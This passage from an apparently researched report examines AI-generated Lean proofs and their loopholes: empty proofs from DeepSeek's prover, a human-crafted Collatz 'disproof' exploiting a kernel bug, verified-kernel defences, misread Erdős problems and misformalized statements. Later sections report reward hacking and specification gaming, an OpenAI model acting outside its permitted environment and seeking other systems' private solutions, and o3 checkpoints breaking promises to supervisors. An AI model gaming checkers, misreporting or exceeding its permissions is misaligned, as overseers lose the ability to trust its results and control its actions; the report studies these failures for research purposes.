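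This is good evidence for the claim of process, because the same training with the same reward produced both real proofs and empty ones. It doesn't establish that the model knew the difference. Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that it may have treated the step as legitimate. Reinforcement learning can produce empty proofs even if the model doesn't know they are empty, as long as some attempts with `apply?` earn a reward.

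GasStationManager expected this to keep happening, since a model that explores enough will find whatever flaws the checker has. One suggested remedy was to mix false statements into the training problems as canaries. If the model "proves" one, the developers know the checker is broken. Rute doubted that a language model would always try to prove a blatantly false statement. GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard every model version caught this way might be left with models that exploit the flaw only on problems that are not canaries.

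GasStationManager also tried using language models as a second checker. Without access to Lean, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both flagged the gap left by `apply?`. But o3 also flagged several correct steps, and both models wrongly rejected another of DeepSeek's proofs, which had passed the proof checkers.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. A counterexample could be much harder to confirm than the one to the Jacobian conjecture. If a number led into a different loop, anyone could follow the sequence around it. But if the sequence grew forever, you would need a proof, because calculating more terms could never establish that.

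On 25 July 2026, six days after Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof. Lean accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate checker Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

Kumar knew that the proof was bogus. He had deliberately exploited a bug he found in Lean's kernel, reportedly to help launch a company that relies on a different checker, which he co-wrote. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. Every other statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept anything, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The reduction showed that Kumar's disproof depended entirely on the bug and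 provided no information about the Collatz sequence.

Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. According to de Moura, the bug was a missing check. When the kernel handles certain complicated definitions, it builds a temporary substitute for part of the definition. The substitute could omit some pieces of the original, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an invalid expression. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

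Nanoda did examine those pieces, but it had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed only about a week earlier. The older version accepted the invalid expression in Kumar's proof. The two checks were not independent, because Kumar's proof was designed to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

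The case shows that a person with AI help could use the loophole, but it doesn't show a model cheating on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, "only publicity stunts". DeepSeek's model is at most a partial exception. Training led it to a flaw in the front end without anyone telling it to exploit anything, but nothing suggests that it went looking for one.

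### Was the second checker a waste?

Critics of Lean took the Collatz case as a reason to question its whole design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean puts far too much into its kernel. In an older design, which Robin Milner devised about half a century ago, a program can create a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions, one for each rule of inference, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. Lean does store it, partly so that other checkers can recheck it. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he considers stored proofs a burdensome backup that can itself fail.

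Two days later, de Moura's postmortem supplied some counterexamples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes it found. These came from a deliberate search, so Paulson could fairly reply that a second checker has still not caught a mistake in a proof that anyone was relying on. But they show that the kernel and nanoda tend to fail in different places.

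A second advantage of stored proofs, which matters more when an AI writes the code, is that people can check them in a program separate from the code that produced them. De Moura makes this point against a proposal to restrict what users can program in Lean. An attacker could get around any such restriction by writing compiled files directly or by altering the computer's memory, so the kernel has to be able to reject a bad proof by itself.

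### Three kinds of defence

The most direct defence against a misleading front end is Comparator, which the Lean website describes as a sandboxed judge for proofs and dates to June 2026. Someone first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem statement without a proof and imports only trusted definitions. Comparator compiles the untrusted solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which can't run code. It then checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. DeepSeek's empty proofs would fail the first check because the theorem would be missing from the export. Rute had proposed much the same combination in May 2025.

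Comparator does not protect against every bug in the kernel. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 list six actual or possible soundness bugs, meaning bugs that could let a false statement through. Four of them did not affect people who used Comparator. The other two, including the one Kumar used, survived the export, and for those the notes recommend an external checker such as nanoda. (A further round of AI testing led to three more fixes in September.)

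Using several kernels is therefore the next defence. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection where anyone can submit one. These checkers are not all independent. A checker called lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

A stronger remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, Breitner began with a checker designed to justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. With Claude's help, he got it to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but recording these justifications made it too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

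The proof interprets every type in Lean as a set and every object of that type as a member of the set. Since `False` has no proofs, its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This argument rules out programming mistakes like the one Kumar used and any contradiction in the logic con-leche implements, as long as set theory is consistent. The proof doesn't make checking slower. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with fewer instructions than the official kernel.

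This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. But this would cause harm only if con-leche also had a mistake of its own and the proof of a later false theorem relied on that mistake.

De Moura is more concerned about the compiler and other supporting software that turn con-leche into a running program, since con-leche's proof doesn't cover them. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so it should not cause errors in both versions.

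### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These defences had their largest test on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every input where this function equals zero has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The people checking this proof used four questions that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out eight days earlier for any AI-written Lean proof. They asked whether the formal statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement and no other, and whether the proof was valid. The statement was the easiest to check because Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust definitions that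 came with the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out any use of `native_decide`. The exported proof came to about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results as they stood that evening:

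| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the whole export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
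| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | Gave no verdict, because they did not support one type used in the proof |

Con-leche also confirmed that the theorems matched a challenge file. By the next day, the official kernel and con-ron had accepted the export too, and a second tool had confirmed the match. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

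Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, but that alone would not have been enough, because Trail of Bits had made the same version display nonsense as a checked proof. The stronger evidence is that other programs checked the exported data without running any of the proof's own code.

The checks may still not have been fully independent of the prover, because Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A blind spot in Claude could in theory have affected all three. But Bailey wrote nanoda separately, dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same export, and con-leche's reliability depends on its consistency proof, not on who wrote it.

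Not every proof will get this much attention. Xena's author once tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that the current method, exporting a whole proof and rechecking it, won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines, while some proposed libraries would exceed a billion. Having several kernels is much less reassuring if only the company that produced a proof has the hardware to check it.

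### A bet on 48 hours

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256, for charity, on whether a flawed Lean proof would fool experts for a while. One, who works on formal methods and computer security, bet that it would, and the other, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, bet that it would not. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result, the proof passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers then spend time on it, but it takes 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of Lean.

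Both sides think that Lean has more bugs to find and that some model will eventually cheat. The affirmative argument is that Lean provides an automatic reward in a domain where AI companies are keen to train models, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces cheating. A model that has learned to get past both Lean and its developers' monitors would probably also be good at fooling human readers. Attackers have also broken computers in ways that nobody had thought to rule out. Rowhammer, for example, is an attack that changes data in memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

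The negative side answers that an exploit is hard to hide from every kind of inspection. If someone writes out the invalid definition in Kumar's disproof as ordinary source code, Lean's elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts could automate this test and run it on every definition in a suspicious proof. Code that tampers with the elaborator needs distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. An exploit of the kernel has to be present in the exported data, where experts can analyze it without running the attacker's code.

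The Collatz case fits the negative side's argument fairly well. Gopinathan's reduction came three days after Kumar's post, but reviewers could tell without it that the proof was a cheat. The proof was also small, and both bettors would presumably find the same trick more worrying in a proof the size of Alpöge's, which met nearly all the conditions of the bet but was correct.

The negative side's chances have improved since the bet because Lean began shipping two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, in October. But the kernels can't catch subtly wrong theorem statements, which also count under the bet and which the negative side admits it has thought less about. If the affirmative side wins, it will more likely do so with a valid proof of the wrong theorem than with a new trick like the Collatz one.

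### How many loopholes are left?

Nobody has measured how often false results get past Lean. The closest thing to a comparison comes from 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of them over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence, because if Lean made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 6 chance that three withdrawn papers all came from the group without it, and a better than even chance if the three count as a single mistake. Xena warns that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody has yet gone through the four questions.

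In the hard case from the section on longer searches, one candidate in 10 million truly succeeds and one in 10,000 is a loophole. By the share formula, further checks would have to stop all but about 1 in 100,000 of these loopholes to bring them down to 1 percent of the accepted results. Extra software tests can't do that. The checks on the Riemann proof plausibly can for loopholes in the elaborator or the kernel, because a false proof would have to get past nanoda as well as two checkers whose algorithm comes with a proof of consistency.

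None of this helps with a wrong statement, since every correct kernel accepts a valid proof of it. If only 1 percent of the loopholes in the hard case were wrong statements and the kernels stopped all the others, the accepted results would still contain ten loopholes for every true success.

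## Do AI systems answer the mathematical question that was asked?

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that remain unsolved, and since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI system called Aletheia, without using Lean, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Most of Aletheia's correct solutions answered a different question from the one Erdős meant, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

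### The Aletheia count

Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose and uses Google's Gemini models in three roles. One writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes in it, and a third revises it. This process repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

The verifier approved solutions to 212 problems. Mathematicians then graded these by hand.

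| Grade | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong solutions from the 200 graded. But 50 of the 63 correct ones (79 percent) satisfied only the literal wording of the problem, so the share of useful solutions would have risen from 6.5 percent to only 21 percent. Joseph Myers, a Lean user, made much the same point in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a forum thread that Asher (2026) started. Kevin Barreto, a member of the Aletheia team, wrote there that he had pushed for translating the solutions into Lean. The team decided against it because of the effort needed to verify that the translated statements were right.

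*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Aletheia's 13 successes include solutions that already existed in the literature. Feng and colleagues put nine of the 13 in that group, so the total doesn't measure how often Aletheia can solve an open problem. The label "open" on Bloom's site is also weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

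The team found it hardest to determine whether a solution was new and whether it addressed the intended problem. Most of the unintended readings came from technical terms with more than one valid meaning. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. For example, a "convolution" can combine two functions over pairs of numbers with a given sum or over pairs with a given product. The number 12 is the sum of two positive whole numbers in 11 ways and the product of two in 6, so the choice can change a problem completely. The other unintended readings came from mistakes on the site or in Erdős's papers.

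### Points on two lines

Problem 654 is one of the 13 successes, but it shows how fine the distinction can be. Erdős asked whether, given $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others, meaning that the number of distances divided by $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

Aletheia found a counterexample with half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one. The horizontal points lie at distances $2^{10}, 2^{11}, 2^{12}, \ldots$ from the crossing point, on both sides of it, and the vertical points lie at distances $3^{10}, 3^{11}, 3^{12}, \ldots$ from it. Any vertical point is equally far from a horizontal point and its mirror image, so the $n/2$ horizontal points lie at only $n/4$ different distances from it. The other points on its own line add at most $n/2-1$ more distances, so the total is below $\tfrac34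 n$.

No four of these points lie on a circle. A circle meets a line at most twice, so a circle through four of them would pass through two on each line. By a standard theorem, the distances from the crossing point to the two points on each line would then have the same product for both lines. But one product is a power of 2 and the other is a power of 3.

In earlier papers, Erdős posed the question with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line. That condition excludes Aletheia's construction, and without it a simple reflection is enough to lose a quarter of the distances. Aletheia also identified the version with the condition and attempted it, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues count the result as a partial solution, although it fully answers the question as the site worded it. A stricter grader might have put it with the 50.

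### A graph with too many vertices

Problem 75, which Feng and colleagues discuss in an appendix, is about infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. Erdős wanted a graph with chromatic number $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which any $n$ vertices include a large independent set. He also meant the graph to have only $\aleph_1$ vertices, but he left this condition out of a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site copied the paper's wording accurately.

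Aletheia answered the listed question by applying a 2020 theorem of Chris Lambie-Hanson. Another DeepMind model answered a stronger version, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed fraction of the $n$ vertices. The missing condition would have excluded this second model's graph.

The vertices of the graph are the pairs $(x,y)$ of members of an ordered set $D$ with $x<y$, and an edge joins $(x,y)$ to $(y,z)$. To find an independent set among $n$ vertices, we can toss a coin for every member of $D$ and keep the pairs whose first member got heads and whose second got tails. No edge joins two of these pairs, because the member they share would have to have got both heads and tails. Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of being kept, so some set of tosses keeps at least $n/4$ of them.

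The coin argument works for any $D$, but the graph needs uncountably many colours only if $D$ is larger than the set of real numbers. Otherwise, we can give each member of $D$ a different infinite string of 0s and 1s. We can then colour the pair $(x,y)$ by the first position where the two strings differ, together with $x$'s digit there. This uses only countably many colours, and $(x,y)$ and $(y,z)$ can't have the same colour, because then $x$ and $y$ would have the same digit at a position where they differ.

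A graph of this type with only $\aleph_1$ vertices always falls into the second case, since there are at least $\aleph_1$ real numbers. The construction therefore can't answer the intended question, whatever $D$ is. Feng and colleagues don't call the listed version trivial. They had to repair the model's proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, and later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote. They learned of the omission only after consulting outside experts, so we could hardly expect the model to have inferred it from the wording.

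### A Lean proof of the easier version

Lean doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on Problem 124, and it returned a Lean proof within hours.

The problem starts with a list of whole numbers $d$, all at least 3, for which the fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$. Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of distinct powers of the numbers in the list? In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include $d^0=1$, once for each $d$.

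That version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. List all the powers in increasing order, starting with the 1s. If no term exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. To check this, let $M$ be the next term, and for each $d$ let $d^{k_d}$ be its first power not yet listed, which is at least $M$. The listed powers of $d$ add up to $(d^{k_d}-1)/(d-1)$, so the total is

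$$\sum_d \frac{d^{k_d}-1}{d-1}\;\ge\;(M-1)\sum_d\frac{1}{d-1}\;\ge\;M-1.$$

This completes the proof. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes the 1s. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins with 3, so the criterion fails at the first term.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis" when he restated the problem. Bloom is less sure. He suggests in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, that Erdős may have known the easy solution and miswritten the question, but he calls this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that all four mathematicians had overlooked it. If they did, Aristotle answered a question that Erdős really asked.

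The Lean statement also had a small mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis. This did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

### Disproofs that expose a bad statement

The Lean statement of Problem 124 came from a public collection that Google DeepMind started. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection, which has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. DeepMind regularly has its prover AlphaProof try to prove and disprove each statement. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations, which are formal statements that differ in meaning from the informal ones they were meant to express.

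AlphaProof learned to prove and disprove mathematical statements from training data of very uneven quality. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. During training, AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each statement, with the choice made at random. It could learn from a statement even when the statement mistranslated the original problem.

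A mistranslation matters a great deal for an open conjecture. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 misformalizations. At least 83 percent of these were errors in translating an accurate informal statement into Lean. In other cases, the informal statement was wrong or left out a condition that specialists take for granted.

Problem 978 needed extra conditions. It concerns a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ that can't be factored. The original question was whether there are infinitely many $n$ for which no prime $p$ has $p^{k-2}$ dividing $f(n)$. A simple polynomial shows what can go wrong:

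$$f(n)=n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)+8.$$

The polynomial $f$ has degree 5 and can't be factored. A product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120 and therefore of 8, so every value of $f$ is divisible by $8=2^3$. The answer for this polynomial is therefore no, for a reason unrelated to what made the question interesting. After several attempts to formalize the problem, people also revised the informal wording, which now requires, among other things, that no prime $p$ has $p^{k-2}$ dividing every value of $f$.

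The polynomial is a true counterexample to the general claim as written, and it also exposes a specification error, because settling the written claim does not settle the intended one. Alpöge's map was only a counterexample, and the lagoon run in CoastRunners only exposed a specification error.

How to interpret a disproof depends on how much people trusted the formal statement. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had written the Lean statements by hand, and a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, and nobody had reason to blame the statements. For an open conjecture, a bad statement can be the more likely explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the formal statements are wrong in a way that makes them easy to disprove, while only 1 in 1,000 of the intended conjectures has a counterexample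 within AlphaProof's reach. Then about 98 percent of its disproofs would expose a bad statement. In the case of the Jacobian conjecture, the intended conjecture itself had a counterexample. Its Lean statement was in the collection before Alpöge announced the counterexample, and a formal proof confirmed that the map refutes that statement.

Comparing statements with the textbook wouldn't catch every bad one either. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture because the listed form follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. In that form, the conjecture is that certain collections are either countable or as large as the set of real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is that no infinite size lies between those two.

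### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Satisfactory answers to three of the Xena Project's four questions about a Lean proof establish only that its formal statement is a theorem. The other question is whether that statement matches the problem that was posed, and a person who knows the subject has to answer it.

Using a statement that someone else wrote before the proof existed helps ensure that the proof answers the question that was asked. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used the existing statement from the DeepMind collection with only technical changes, so the company couldn't choose a convenient version. The proof shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, a case the official prize problem allows. It doesn't settle what happens without such a force, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish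 which of the two questions matters more.

Benchmarks that accept either a proof or a disproof are especially vulnerable to faulty statements, because a model can get easy credit whether a mistake makes the statement trivially true or trivially false. Epoch AI, a research group, uses this format for a set of open conjectures in Lean. The format allows far more problems than one that requires the model to produce a concrete object, such as a graph.

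For the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, there seems to be no count like the one for Aletheia. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that they contain 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half were unverified at release. These figures don't show how many results answer the question the problem's author intended. Some of the papers include Lean code, but that doesn't settle the matter unless someone has compared the Lean statements with the original problems. Aletheia's 79 percent is a poor guide to the OpenAI results because OpenAI used a different model on a different set of problems.

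### Misreading or gaming?

In a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues on the Aletheia team write that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to misinterpret it "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when a human expert would find that reading obviously unintended. They say this fits the known tendencies towards specification gaming and reward hacking.

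All 50 solutions are loopholes in the sense of $C$ and $I$, because the verifier accepted them and they don't answer the question Erdős intended. It is much less clear that reward contributed to them. Aletheia lacked information about the site's conventions, and it answered Problem 75 exactly as written. For Problem 654, it pointed out the other version and attempted it, which one would not expect from a system trying to pass off an easy answer as a hard one.

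The apparent preference for easy readings could also come from selection, because the graders saw only solutions that the verifier had approved. Suppose a model is equally likely to read an ambiguous problem in the intended way or in an easier way. If it can solve 2 percent of the intended versions and 50 percent of the easier ones, 1 percent of all its attempts solve the intended problem and 25 percent solve the easier one. About 96 percent of its correct solutions then answer the easier question, even though the model has no preference between the readings.

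This explanation fits the claim of process rather well, because it needs no motive. Reward could still add to the effect, since reinforcement learning that rewards any valid proof would make easy readings more common. One result suggests that careless wording isn't the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice on the ten research problems in FirstProof, entering each problem verbatim. On the fifth problem, experts judged one run correct and found that the other had misinterpreted the question, so the wording didn't force the misreading. But the two runs used different versions of Gemini, and a single problem can't show whether reward was responsible.

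Several tests could distinguish between the explanations. The easiest would be to rerun the Erdős problems with Bloom's conventions in the prompt. If the misreadings mostly disappeared, missing information would be the likely cause. However, clearer wording might also signal that the graders care, as with Astra and the chess engine.

A more direct test would use ambiguous problems whose unintended reading is harder than the intended one. A model that merely misunderstands problems should mistakenly choose both harder and easier readings, while a reward-seeking model should mainly err towards easier ones. The researchers would have to record the model's first reading in every attempt, including the failures, because counting only successful attempts would also favour easier readings.

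DeepMind could also look at the reasoning logs, which the team has already searched for signs of copying. If the model identified the intended question, failed to solve it, and then answered an easier one without mentioning the change, that would be evidence of gaming.

None of these tests would show where such a habit came from. To find out, researchers could compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. If the later version chose easy readings more often on its first attempt, before any failure or selection, that training would be the likely cause.

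## Do models that search harder also cheat more?

The claim of disposition is that training a model to find counterexamples also trains it to game specifications. The strongest case for this comes from a single OpenAI model that disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. OpenAI suspended staff access to the same model because of how it behaved when used inside the company.

### The unit distance model

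In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$. That exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, because $\log\log n$ grows without limit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as $n$ grows.

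OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its model had disproved this conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. For infinitely many values of $n$, the proof constructs arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The gain is very small, since $n^{0.014}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ is about $3\times10^{21}$, but the conjecture is about long-run growth, so any fixed positive $\delta$ refutes it. The older grid can be described using the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more unit distances.

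OpenAI designed this general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and staff also used it for other tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the model often kept looking for ways past restrictions where earlier models had given up, and that it had acted outside its permitted environment. OpenAI attributes both the useful work and the unwanted actions to the model's persistence.

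One of these incidents began when the model, working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, invented a better schedule for lowering the learning rate. Six later record entries cited the idea. The improvement was real, so the model fooled no checker, but it exceeded what OpenAI had permitted. Another incident was closer to specification gaming. OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem, and the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A copied solution would pass the check without being the model's own work.

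Persistence can produce more of these incidents even if the model is no more inclined to break rules at any given moment. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of trying something forbidden in each hour of work. It will do so in 1 percent of one-hour tasks, 21 percent of day-long tasks and 63 percent of tasks that take 100 hours. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so the model may have forgotten some of the rules it broke. (OpenAI later retrained it to remember them better.)

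A model cheats when it finds a loophole and uses it. Let $a$ be the chance that it finds a loophole in a given task, and $u$ the chance that it uses a loophole it has found, so that it cheats on a share $au$ of its tasks. A weak model with $a=0.1$ and $u=0.5$ cheats on 5 percent of them. A strong model with $a=0.9$ and $u=0.05$ cheats on 4.5 percent, although it finds nine times as many loopholes. Training a model to search for counterexamples could plausibly raise $a$, because finding a loophole is also a search. The claim about disposition is much more worrying if that training also raises $u$.

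### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, come close to measuring $u$ in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

The researchers wanted to know how far o3 acted on its beliefs about its grader, the automated checker that scored its answers. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

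Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In these documents, OpenAI's grader prefers, for example, single quotation marks in code, and the company's leaders prefer double ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses single quotation marks at rate $R_1$ and the second at rate $R_2$, the gap $R_1-R_2$ measures how much more the model follows the grader's preference than the leaders'. An earlier version of the experiment failed because it described only one authority's preference, and models assumed that the other authorities shared it.

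The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the rival authority was the users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to the documents. But the growth in the grader's favour was clear on only two of the four tests that the paper discusses in most detail, and mixed on the other two.

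Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, while leaders want honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
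|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks, rather than honesty, made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high for the early checkpoint and 68 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model mostly keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

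This is good evidence that a training run aimed at capabilities can increase how much a model seeks reward from its grader. But reward-seeking isn't the same as gaming. A reward-seeking model has to do the task if its checker has no loopholes. A model can also learn one narrow way to game its checker, such as skipping difficult tests, without seeking reward in general.

The experiment also doesn't show what in the training caused the change. If o3's graders sometimes rewarded loopholes, the model may have learned to follow the grader from those successes rather than from solving problems. Højmark and colleagues found that training on loopholes can have this effect. They measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b,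 compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 compared with 2. The claim of disposition holds only if training on legitimate solutions also has this effect.

### Before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured gaming directly in four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning on a mix that included mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The researchers gave both models eight tests, including the programming problems with a wrong test and the customer service job with its rating link. In another test, a model doing data entry finds that one task file is empty and can either report this or invent an answer. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

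In all four pairs, the second model's gaming rate was 32 to 170 percent higher than the first's. The increase was smallest in the pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the pairs, the rate quadrupled on coding tests and rose by 43 percent on the rest. Training on mathematics and code was therefore associated with more gaming even in tasks such as customer service.

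Some of the increase came from greater ability. Before the extra training, models often got stuck on complicated tasks such as data entry before they could cheat. But two of the eight tests were multiple-choice questions where cheating took no skill. In one of them, the prompt stated which wrong answer would score best. Since gaming rose on seven of the eight tests, it must have risen on at least one of these two, which points to an increase in $u$.

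Letting a trained model think for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models tested at both settings gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model gamed less with more effort on at least one test, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. How a developer trains a model seems to affect gaming more than how long the model searches on a given task.

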